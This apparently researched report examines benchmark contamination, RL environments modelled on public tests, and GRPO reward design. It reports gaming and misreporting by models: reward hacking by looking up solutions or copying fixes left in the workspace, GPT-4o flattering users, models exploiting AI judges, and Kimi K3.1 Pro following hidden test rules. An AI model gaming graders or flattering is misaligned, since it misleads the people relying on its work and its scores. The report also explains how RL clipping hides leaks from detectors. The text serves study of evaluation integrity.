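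The researchers leaked the questions in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on the questions together with worked answers from a stronger reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, it attempted the questions and received rewards for its answers, but was given no worked solutions. The table gives average scores across the six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

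| Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.4% | 33.3% |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| Clean | Leaked questions included | 39.7% | 37.6% |
| Leaked questions included | None | 47.2% | 40.7% |
| Leaked questions included | Clean | 45.5% | 41.7% |
| Leaked questions included | Leaked questions included | 45.0% | 39.0% |

Fine-tuning on clean data raised Qwen's average score by 11.3 points, and adding leaked benchmark questions raised it by another 8.8. For Llama, the leaked questions added 7.4 points. They made little difference in reinforcement learning. Compared with clean reinforcement learning, they lowered Qwen's score by 0.8 points and raised Llama's by 2.2, which Wang and colleagues do not consider significant. One likely reason is that fine-tuning on a worked answer gives the model a solution it could not have found,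 whereas reinforcement learning only strengthens what the model has already managed to do. The reinforcement-learning runs were also short.

Most of the advantage from fine-tuning on leaked benchmark material remained after reinforcement learning on clean data. Wang and colleagues report a remaining advantage of 7.1 points for Qwen, but they compared the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. Against a clean model given the same reinforcement learning, the lead is 5.0 points (45.5 − 40.5). The equivalent lead for Llama is 6.3 points.

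In both studies, models kept some benefit from a leak after clean post-training. During reinforcement learning, that benefit grew from almost nothing in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment but shrank from 8.8 points to 5.0 in Wang and colleagues'. The timing of the leak probably explains the difference. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models had trained on 23 billion tokens of other text since the leak, so they had a hidden advantage that reinforcement learning could recover. Wang and colleagues' models had just finished training on full solutions, so their advantage was already visible.

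### Why detectors fail after reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues also tried ten methods of detecting the leak. Each method rates how familiar a question seems to the model. The researchers measured how often each method rated a leaked question as more familiar than one the model had not seen, so random guessing would score 50%.

After the leaked fine-tuning, the best method, LiRA, scored 89% on the Qwen model. LiRA assumes that the tester knows what kind of data the model trained on, which outsiders usually don't know. A simpler method called Loss, which uses the probability the model assigns to its own answers, scored 75%. After a short run of clean reinforcement learning, LiRA fell to 80% and Loss to 61%. In a longer run of 156 training steps, Loss and two similar methods fell to nearly 50%.

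The model's benchmark scores remained high, so reinforcement learning had not erased what it learned from the leaked questions. Extra supervised fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak, so more training alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues traced the concealment to clipping, which limits how far one training step can change the model. When they switched clipping off, the Loss detection method still scored about 73% after reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement-learning methods use clipping, so a developer could hide a leak this way unintentionally.

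Detection was even harder when the leak came in the final stage of training. The researchers fine-tuned four models that already reasoned at length, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, only on leaked questions with full chains of reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, and the smallest gain was 2.7 points. Nearly all the detectors did little better than guessing, and even LiRA averaged only around 60%.

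The detectors failed because training raised the models' confidence by about the same amount on seen and unseen questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a way of reasoning that suited the whole benchmark, not just the answers to particular questions. If so, part of the increase in scores reflects a real improvement at that kind of question. This makes exposure harder to distinguish from targeting, because training on half of a test also prepares a model for the other half.

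### Practice on similar problems

The finding by Thankaraj and colleagues that synthetic lookalikes can inflate a score as much as the test set itself rests on a measure they call the Inflation Score. It measures how much better a model does on a benchmark than on a separate test of equal difficulty, and how far extra training data widens that gap:

Inflation Score = (benchmark − separate test, with the extra data) − (benchmark − separate test, without it).

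Suppose a model scores 60% on the benchmark and 58% on the separate test. After training on synthetic lookalikes, it scores 75% and 63%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 12, so the inflation is 10 points. The other 5 points of the benchmark gain also appear on the separate test, so they count as real improvement.

Thankaraj and colleagues tested what models learn from problems that resemble GSM8K by rewriting the benchmark as Factory-GSM, which keeps the steps of each solution but changes each problem's setting. Models that had trained on the lookalike problems did substantially worse on it. Their training had apparently improved their performance on problems worded like GSM8K more than their arithmetic.

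Standard filters do not catch such data, and NVIDIA's is designed to keep items that share only a benchmark's style. Thankaraj and colleagues had better but still imperfect results comparing gradients, the changes that each example would make to a model's weights. Two problems with very different wording can push the weights in the same direction, which suggests that training on one prepares the model for the other. An audit of 46 models with public weights found patterns like those in the experiments, but it could not cover the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

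*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven public models that other teams had trained to do well on SWE-bench, using records of agents fixing software issues. The new tests came from Django, which supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each required a model to write a missing function, complete a half-finished one, or find and repair a broken one. LiveCodeBench served as a more distant comparison. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost relative to the model it started from.

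| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
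| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

All seven models improved greatly on SWE-bench, but 18 of the 28 other results got worse. Many of the changes are small enough to be chance, since each Django test has 359 tasks and each model attempted each task once. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because the first six models all got worse at both completing and repairing code, while five of those six got better at writing code.

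The comparison is somewhat unfair to these models, because their developers trained them to work as agents with tools and Shibaev and colleagues tested them without any. Two of them, OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B, sometimes failed to follow the instructions, which accounts for some of the largest losses. DeepSWE-Preview, which is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, lost almost nothing. Its developers used reinforcement learning, so the result fits Kocyigit and Yildirim's finding that gains from reinforcement learning carry over better. But it also started from a newer model than the other six, and one example is not enough to separate the two explanations.

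Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all their models the same training for the test, which removed most of the newer models' lead. This method works without knowing which developers had already done such training, but it requires permission to train the models, which outsiders have only when the weights are public.

### The dispute over Qwen and MATH-500

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, on a set of practice problems. They varied what earned a reward and measured the effect on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4% before this training.

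| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers at random, which gives a model no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The same method mostly failed on Llama and Ai2's OLMo 2, whose scores either rose slightly or fell.

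Shao and colleagues proposed that the training had brought out Qwen's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, the model wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 61% of the time when it wrote Python and 28% when it did not. After training, it wrote Python in more than 90% of its answers. When the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The habit therefore matters, but it is not the whole explanation. Rewarding wrong answers still raised the model's score on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld rewards from answers that contained Python.

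In July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*: Qwen had seen the test. They gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then the correct answer.

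The model was probably not just following clues in the opening words, because good guessing would not depend so strongly on a problem's date. It exactly completed 20% of the 2024 AIME problems, but none of the 2025 AIME problems and none of the LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release. Qwen2.5 had therefore almost certainly trained on MATH-500 problems. Wu and colleagues think these came from web pages such as GitHub repositories, and nothing in the result suggests that Alibaba included them on purpose.

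The same kind of probe can also miss exposure. Wang and colleagues tested it as one of their ten detectors, and it scored only 53% on the Qwen model they had fine-tuned on leaked questions, even before any reinforcement learning.

#### The test on clean data

Exposure alone did not prove that memory explained Qwen's gains from random rewards, because the model might have been so good at mathematics that almost any training helped. Wu and colleagues reasoned that random rewards should then also work on problems the model could not have seen. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them, and kept 300 for testing.

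The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. The researchers used a graded reward instead. For a model's answer *a* and a correct answer *b*, it is approximately

1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1).

If the correct answer is 8,586.0, an answer of 8,586.3 earns 0.85 and an answer of 8,686 earns 0.49.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced slight gains on five-step problems, which mostly vanished on ten-step problems. When the researchers rewarded bad answers and withheld rewards from good ones, performance collapsed. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by prompting Qwen to retrieve memorised answers.

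The experiment shows that random rewards do not improve Qwen at every kind of mathematics. It is weaker evidence for memorisation, because long sums differ from MATH-500 problems in ways besides being new. They contain no words, require high precision, and may not be made easier by knowing when to write a program. New competition problems would be a closer comparison. Shao and colleagues reported results on AIME 2025, where every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This supports Wu and colleagues, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

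Shao and colleagues also have evidence that Qwen did not rely only on remembered answers. It still solved familiar problems after they changed the numbers, which would have made a memorised answer wrong. When they changed the story around a problem, however, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorised methods for familiar-looking problems as well as answers to particular ones.

Part of the gain may appear because testers underestimated the model before training, and may have little to do with ability or memory. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much lower when the tester wraps each question in the official chat format, which a base model has not learned to use. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the score it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection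 to several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, because the starting scores in those papers differ from the official ones.

#### Later experiments

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that the effect is limited to contaminated Qwen models. In one run, random rewards raised a Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. This version of Llama had learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of exposure to MATH-500. Their result therefore shows the effect outside Qwen, but not in a model known to be uncontaminated. One of the researchers works for Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

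Chen and colleagues argue that whether a model benefits from random rewards depends on how strong it is. They calculate that if a model makes G attempts at a problem and n are correct, the correct attempts receive on average n(G − n)/G fewer units of credit under random rewards than under accurate ones. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 units if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Accurate rewards would have given the correct attempts exactly this much credit, so random rewards give them none on average. The formula can explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but not why they would improve it.

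*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) reports training a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem and put its answer on the last line. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and the large gain depended on keeping that instruction. Since the training included neither real questions nor correct answers, the gain must have come from something the model could already do. A large gain from random rewards therefore does not, by itself, indicate that a model has memorised the test.

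*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from the same month, considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. The evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 is much stronger than the evidence that this exposure caused most of the gain. The evidence of exposure is enough to make an improvement by Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 unconvincing as support for a new training method. The method should also work on other models and newer problems.

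### From small models to frontier labs

The experiments with deliberate leaks used models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the effects, including forgetting, may differ in models many times larger. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, the visible advantage of five leaked copies disappeared within 23 billion tokens. Baidu's ERNIE pre-trained on about 1,300 times as much text as the models in that experiment, and could still reproduce 80% of GSM8K at the end. Nobody outside Baidu knows how often or how late the questions appeared in ERNIE's training, but a developer clearly cannot rely on a large model forgetting them.

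The small models also had more room to improve. Before any fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues' Llama model averaged about 15% on their six benchmarks, so memorised answers could help with many questions. A frontier model has that much room only on new and difficult benchmarks, but companies are most eager to announce their scores on those.

The experiments differ most from commercial practice in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues' longest run had 156 steps and used 10,000 questions. They predict that longer runs would make every existing detector useless. They also found that leaked questions in reinforcement learning add nothing significant, but this may not hold for a lab that trains for much longer, because it could reward a model for the same question many more times. Kimi K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, and its outputs included hidden rules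 from Terminal-Bench that its predecessor's mostly did not. Long training can evidently leave traces of a test rather than always hiding them.

Frontier labs also train for many abilities at once, unlike the teams that prepared small models for SWE-bench alone, so Shibaev and colleagues' results are no reason to expect a frontier model to lose its skill at completing code when its SWE-bench score rises. Their warning is most relevant when choosing between two models with similar scores, because a few points on one benchmark may not predict which model is better at a related task.

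## How reinforcement-learning rewards change the incentive

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires tasks and an automatic way to check the results, but not worked answers. Many benchmarks already provide both, so a lab that can run one of them has nearly everything it needs to train on it, or on new tasks that copy its design.

### A benchmark and an RL environment have the same parts

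An RL environment consists of a task, a workspace where the model can act, and a grader that scores the outcome. Barber and Denain give software repair as one example in an early 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, for which they gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups. The table compares such an environment with SWE-bench Verified.

| Part | SWE-bench Verified | A similar RL environment |
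|---|---|---|
| Task | A bug report from a Python project | A bug report from some other project |
| Workspace | The project's code before the repair, with tools to edit and run it | The same |
| Grader | Hidden tests | Hidden tests |
| Use of the result | Counts towards a published percentage | Changes the model's weights |

Building benchmarks and building training environments take the same skills. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the best designers of training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". An employee of an environment start-up estimated that customers asked for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

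Evaluation and training often use the same software too. NVIDIA's library of environments, *NeMo Gym*, is for both evaluating and improving models. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts environments, offers about 365,000 tasks through one interface for "evals and RL training". They include two public test sets, the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 and the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp. Customers have good reason to run these as tests, but the interface would also let them train on the tasks, so keeping the two uses separate depends on the customer.

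Coding environments also come from the same raw material as coding benchmarks. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis describe how the makers of SWE-rebench turned public GitHub histories into tasks. They started with 450,000 proposed code changes and applied several conditions, including that at least one test failed before the human fix and that all of those tests passed afterwards. Fewer than 5% of the changes met these conditions, which left 21,336 tasks. Kourabi and Patel expect that the large labs use a similar automated process. They also report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

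SWE-bench draws on only 12 projects. A lab can leave those 12 out and still train a model on the same kind of repair in thousands of others. Whether that counts as benchmark targeting or ordinary training depends on whether the lab wanted a higher score or a better programmer, and the data would look identical in either case.

### One update of group-relative training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares several attempts at the same task. One update works like this:

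1. The model attempts a task eight times. Suppose that two attempts pass the hidden tests and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0.
2. The training program calculates the mean reward, 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43.
3. It gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Each pass gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.
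4. It changes the model's weights to make the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

In this basic version, every step of an attempt receives the same advantage. The program does not identify which step made the attempt succeed, so a pass also strengthens steps that did not contribute to it.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A task that the model solves 2% of the time would produce eight failures in 85% of groups of eight. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 73%, but each attempt uses computing time.

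Labs therefore want tasks that a model solves sometimes but not always. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees looked for a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Benchmark makers look for similar tasks because a test that every model passes, or every model fails, cannot rank them.

Data sellers advertise this mix of passes and failures. *Data your model hasn't seen*, a catalogue from the data company Toloka, lists 1,500 private command-line tasks that a leading model passed between one and five times in eight attempts. A group of eight attempts with one to five passes contains both passes and failures, so GRPO can learn from it. The same mix would also make the tasks a good benchmark for models of that strength.

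Tasks do not stay at the edge of models' abilities for long. Jerry Wu, chief executive of the environment company Halluminate, estimates that his company must double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). At that rate, environments would become 8 to 16 times as complex in two years. Labs therefore need a steady supply of new hard tasks, and each new public benchmark gives them a detailed example of what such tasks could look like.

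### Evidence that labs model environments on public tests

NVIDIA gives the clearest first-hand account. Its Nemotron 3.5 report describes an environment the company built around the question categories of the Finance Agent benchmark. Moonshot has disclosed less. Its launch post on the Kimi blog credits K3.1 Pro's gains to joint reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains", with a shared platform for checking the quality of environments. The post lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 first among its results, but it does not name the environments or say whether the quality checks looked for benchmark tasks. Maier concluded that outsiders cannot attribute the gains to anything more specific than more and better reinforcement learning.

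Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has described benchmark targeting as a general practice, though he named no lab. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published on 19 December 2025, he wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks. He argued that they are verifiable environments almost by construction, so labs can easily optimise for them with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, and that teams inevitably build environments close to whatever the benchmarks cover. He wrote that "Training on the test set is a new art form," but in the process he describes, teams build new tasks similar to those in the test and do not copy its questions. Karpathy is an investor in Prime Intellect, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), so his criticism at least does not promote his own investment.

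Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had made a similar point a month earlier in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard evaluations and yet, when asked to fix a bug, could introduce a second one and then bring back the first. In pre-training, he said, developers didn't have to choose their data because they used all of it. In reinforcement learning they do have to choose, and he thought that people who want good scores on release day take inspiration from the evaluations, though inadvertently. Sutskever had left OpenAI in 2024 and introduced his remark about companies' teams that build training environments with "From what I hear", so he was offering an informed opinion about other people's work. Reward hacking normally means that a model finds a way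 to earn a reward without doing the task, but Patel suggested that the real reward hackers were the researchers.

Karpathy and Sutskever know how labs work, and the incentive they describe is clear. But neither gave evidence about a particular model, and both may have been repeating what others in a small industry say.

#### What labs spend

Reported spending shows that environments have become important, but not how many of them imitate a benchmark. According to Barber and Denain, *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year and expects the labs' total to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If Anthropic started at $50 million and grew at the same rate,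 it would reach $150 million to $250 million. Both figures can be right, since a company may not spend the full budget it discusses.

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. They say OpenAI bought hundreds of imitation websites, at about $20,000 each, to train an agent to use the web. The six largest Chinese labs reportedly spend $500 million a year with American data firms, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that this figure covers much more than environments.

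Most of Barber and Denain's sources put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so several labs may well train their models on the same tasks. If those tasks resemble a public benchmark, the labs' scores on it will rise together, and comparing the labs would reveal nothing unusual.

#### What sellers offer

Sellers openly link their products to public benchmarks. Toloka's catalogue has a "Related benchmarks" entry for most of its datasets. It offers 2,000 scientific programming tasks in the SciCode benchmark's file format and 200 tasks built to the "format and taxonomy" of Terminal-Bench Science. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* lists software tasks that work with SWE-bench's tools and a set called GDPval-Verified, whose name includes that of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Surge AI lets approved labs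 train on a full dataset and pay only if it "moves the metrics that matter". Turing's *Agentic Environments* labels its environment types with the benchmark names τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld.

These advertisements show that lookalike tasks are for sale and that sellers expect labs to want them, but not who, if anyone, has bought them. A shared format is also weak evidence of targeting, because it makes tasks easier to use with a lab's existing software.

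Some companies sell both benchmarks and training environments. In August 2026, Halluminate published a benchmark of 88 tasks from simulated company acquisitions, on which the best of seven leading models averaged 51%. Its business is to find such weaknesses and build training environments for them. Wu says four of the five top American labs with closed models are paying customers. A bank that wants an AI analyst would welcome this work, but the published score becomes less independent when the company that tests the models also helps train them. Sean Cai raised this conflict of interest in a conference talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarised.

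Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) alleges that data companies in the Chinese market publish benchmarks with ambiguous questions or overly narrow graders so that well-known models fail, then sell matching practice sets to the worried developers. It also alleges that some reword test questions to help developers raise their scores, which would be test-set exposure. The article relies heavily on unnamed insiders and on a blog by Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher. It may describe a real business, but it does not establish that any particular lab bought such material.

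### How a reward can teach a hidden rule

Reinforcement learning can make a model behave as though it had read a hidden test, even if the test's text was never in its training data. Suppose a task asks for a table of measurements without mentioning rounding, but the hidden test accepts only values rounded to two decimal places. If all eight of the model's attempts are otherwise correct but only two happen to round this way, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The model becomes more likely to round to two places the next time it sees the task.

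With repeated updates, the model comes to follow the rule regularly rather than by accident. If p is the model's current chance of following the rule, an average GRPO step on this one choice raises the log-odds of p by an amount proportional to √(p(1 − p)). If the constant of proportionality is 1, p rises from 10% to 91% in 11 updates. Real training takes smaller steps and needs more of them, but p still rises.

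The model may also learn to state the rule. A reasoning model generates reasoning text before it acts, and the reward reinforces that text along with the actions. If attempts that begin with "the output must have two decimal places" pass more often, the model will produce that sentence more often and can end up treating the rule as part of its instructions.

The rule can then enter another model's training as ordinary text. Kourabi and Patel report that labs keep the records of earlier runs and use them in later stages of training. If a successful attempt in those records states a hidden rule, the next model would train on it, and a search for the original test script would not find it.

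Whether this counts as exposure or targeting depends on where the task came from. If the task came from the benchmark itself, its hidden test was used to grade the model during training, which is test-set exposure even if the model never saw the script. If a supplier wrote a similar task with the same unstated convention, the lab was only targeting the benchmark. The model's behaviour could be the same in both cases.

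#### Two readings of the Kimi result

This mechanism could also explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro's outputs repeatedly include rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests. The simpler explanation is that the model's training data contained the test scripts.

But rewards can reinforce only what the model sometimes does by chance. The model in the rounding example had a fair chance of choosing two decimal places, whereas it would almost never guess an arbitrary function name that a hidden test requires. If the chance of guessing the name were 1 in 100,000, 128 attempts would include a success only 0.13% of the time. Accurate recall of an arbitrary name, or of a long passage from a test script, would therefore suggest that the model had seen the text rather than learned it through rewards.

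The published examples give mixed evidence. Pass-or-fail feedback can easily teach a model to leave out the correction in the food-radioactivity task, because that is a yes-or-no choice. The exact vocal ranges in the Bach task are harder to learn this way, because a pass would have shown only that the piece stayed within the permitted limits, not where they were.

Rewards can also teach a model a general habit of looking for unstated requirements. Turing deliberately encourages this by basing part of the grade in its environments on whether the agent finds requirements that are in the files but not in the prompt. In one of its tasks, an agent has to find the exchange rate in a separate spreadsheet, or every amount in its sales plan will be 95 times too large. This habit is useful as long as the requirement is somewhere in the workspace. If training also includes faulty tasks whose requirements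 appear nowhere, the model can pass them only by guessing what the grader checks for. But guessing alone would not explain why K3.1 Pro kept following hidden rules that the edited instructions contradicted.

The outputs do not show whether K3.1 Pro encountered the test's rules as text or through rewards. Moonshot could settle the question by disclosing whether its training environments included Terminal-Bench tasks or copies of them. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge AI sells to Moonshot, but their estimate predates K3.1 and does not identify which datasets were sold.

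### What different rewards encourage

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever its grader rewards, including outputs the grader rewards by mistake. Each design in the table has legitimate uses and characteristic side effects.

| Reward | What earns it | What it can also encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Passing the checks | Loopholes, and neglect of anything the checks do not cover |
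| Rubric with an AI judge | Meeting written criteria, in the judge's opinion | Writing to please the judge |
| Model of human preference | Answers that people are likely to choose | Attractive style, agreement and flattery |
| Penalty for wrong answers | Being right, or admitting uncertainty | Declining to answer too often |

Unit tests are easy to run and consistent, but a model may pass them without solving the problem itself. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that looked up a solution online or found the human fix in later versions of the code left in the workspace. They also noted that many different programs pass the same tests and some are much better designed, but the reward does not measure that difference. METR's maintainers found the same weakness in SWE-bench Verified when they rejected working fixes.

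When a task has several checks, the reward also depends on how they are combined. Turing offers one score that requires every essential ("core") check to pass and another that counts the share of all checks passed. Suppose a task has four core checks and six minor ones. Attempt A passes all the core checks and one minor check, while attempt B passes three core checks and all the minor ones. Under the strict score, A scores 1 and B scores 0. Under the proportional score, A scores 5/10 and B scores 9/10, which would train the model towards the attempt that failed the task. However, the proportional score can still rank attempts when none of them fully succeeds. Turing's default gives partial credit but makes most of it depend on the core checks.

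Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions without a single correct wording. In TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, an October 2026 interview, Yunzhong He of Scale AI compares the method to a history exam in which a professor writes a marking scheme that lets a less knowledgeable teaching assistant grade the papers. In reinforcement learning, the grader is another language model with its own weaknesses. These include a preference for its own outputs and a sensitivity to the order in which it reads the answers, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026). A model that trains against such a judge for long enough can learn to exploit these weaknesses. If a benchmark uses the same judge, the model's benchmark score will rise too.

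In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in trials with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. Because users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, the test was unlikely to reveal the problem. A developer that trained a model on votes from Arena would run a similar risk.

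#### Why scoring rules reward guessing

Some side effects come from the scoring rule that nearly all benchmarks use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, 2025) points out that right-or-wrong scoring gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0, so the best strategy is always to guess.

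The same rule pushes a model in the same direction when it is used in training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question it cannot answer reliably, with two lucky guesses, four wrong guesses and two admissions of ignorance. With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO gives the lucky guesses an advantage of +1.73 and the other six attempts −0.58 each, so it discourages admitting ignorance as much as guessing wrong. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, the mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The advantages are then +1.51 for the correct guesses, +0.30 for the admissions of ignorance and −0.90 for the wrong answers, so the update makes admissions of ignorance more likely.

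A developer could penalize wrong answers in training even if benchmarks don't, but its model would then rank lower. OpenAI published an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model has higher accuracy, but with a penalty of one point for each mistake, it would score −51 and the newer model −4.

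Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few new tests of honesty would leave the main incentive in place. They suggest that each question state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure. The threshold has to suit the purpose, because a very high one would reward a model for declining questions it could probably answer.

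Reporting errors separately is a smaller step. Maier notes that false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's internal hallucination test. Readers would also need to know how many claims each model made to interpret this drop, because a model can reduce its errors by being more accurate or by making fewer claims.

### Varied tasks, altered graders and private tests

A developer can make remembering hidden rules less useful to a model by changing them. If a task has four versions with different requirements, each stated in that version's files, a model that always applies one remembered rule will pass a quarter of the time, while a model that reads the files can pass every time. Changing the grader's strictness is easier but less effective. Toloka lets customers set its graders looser for training and stricter for evaluation, but two settings of one grader may miss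 the same errors.

Private tests help only if they stay out of training. Toloka advertises its data as unpublished and licenses the same datasets for evaluation, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A lab could license a dataset as a private test while a rival trains on it, which would favour the rival in a comparison of their models. Buyers would therefore need to know who else has a licence and for what purpose.

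Labs pursue variety more willingly than other remedies because it also makes their products more useful. Yunzhong He says that producing large amounts of data resembling a leaderboard becomes benchmaxxing, but accepts that any data that improves an ability will have something in common with tests of that ability. He says developers have to find a balance. In the same interview, Yiyou Sun, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on a benchmark of professional tasks, argues that models improved so quickly at programming partly because developers had so many benchmarks to chase. He says that chasing a benchmark's score produces a real benefit if its tasks are worth doing.

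Sutskever doubted how far such practice carries over. He compared today's models to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and memorises every technique. A second student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well will probably have the better career. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* questions the point of teaching models to browse the web or use spreadsheets in advance, since a system that learned as people do would pick up these skills on the job. One of Barber and Denain's environment founders observed that practice on mathematics carried over to other abilities less well than other training did.

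Since then, models have settled open mathematical problems and finished ARC-AGI-3's withheld games, so this kind of training has at least not limited their abilities to the public tests. It is harder to tell how much a given environment contributes. Toloka reports training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B for 72 GRPO steps on 1,540 simulated office tasks. The model gained 3.4 to 8.9 points on three benchmarks that were not in its training. It also checked the company's policies before changing anything in 81.5% of held-out tasks, up from 49.6%, a habit that would be useful to a real employer. But Toloka sells these environments, and it lists the same three benchmarks as "related" to another of its office datasets. It also says the gains were largest where the environments matched the work being tested.

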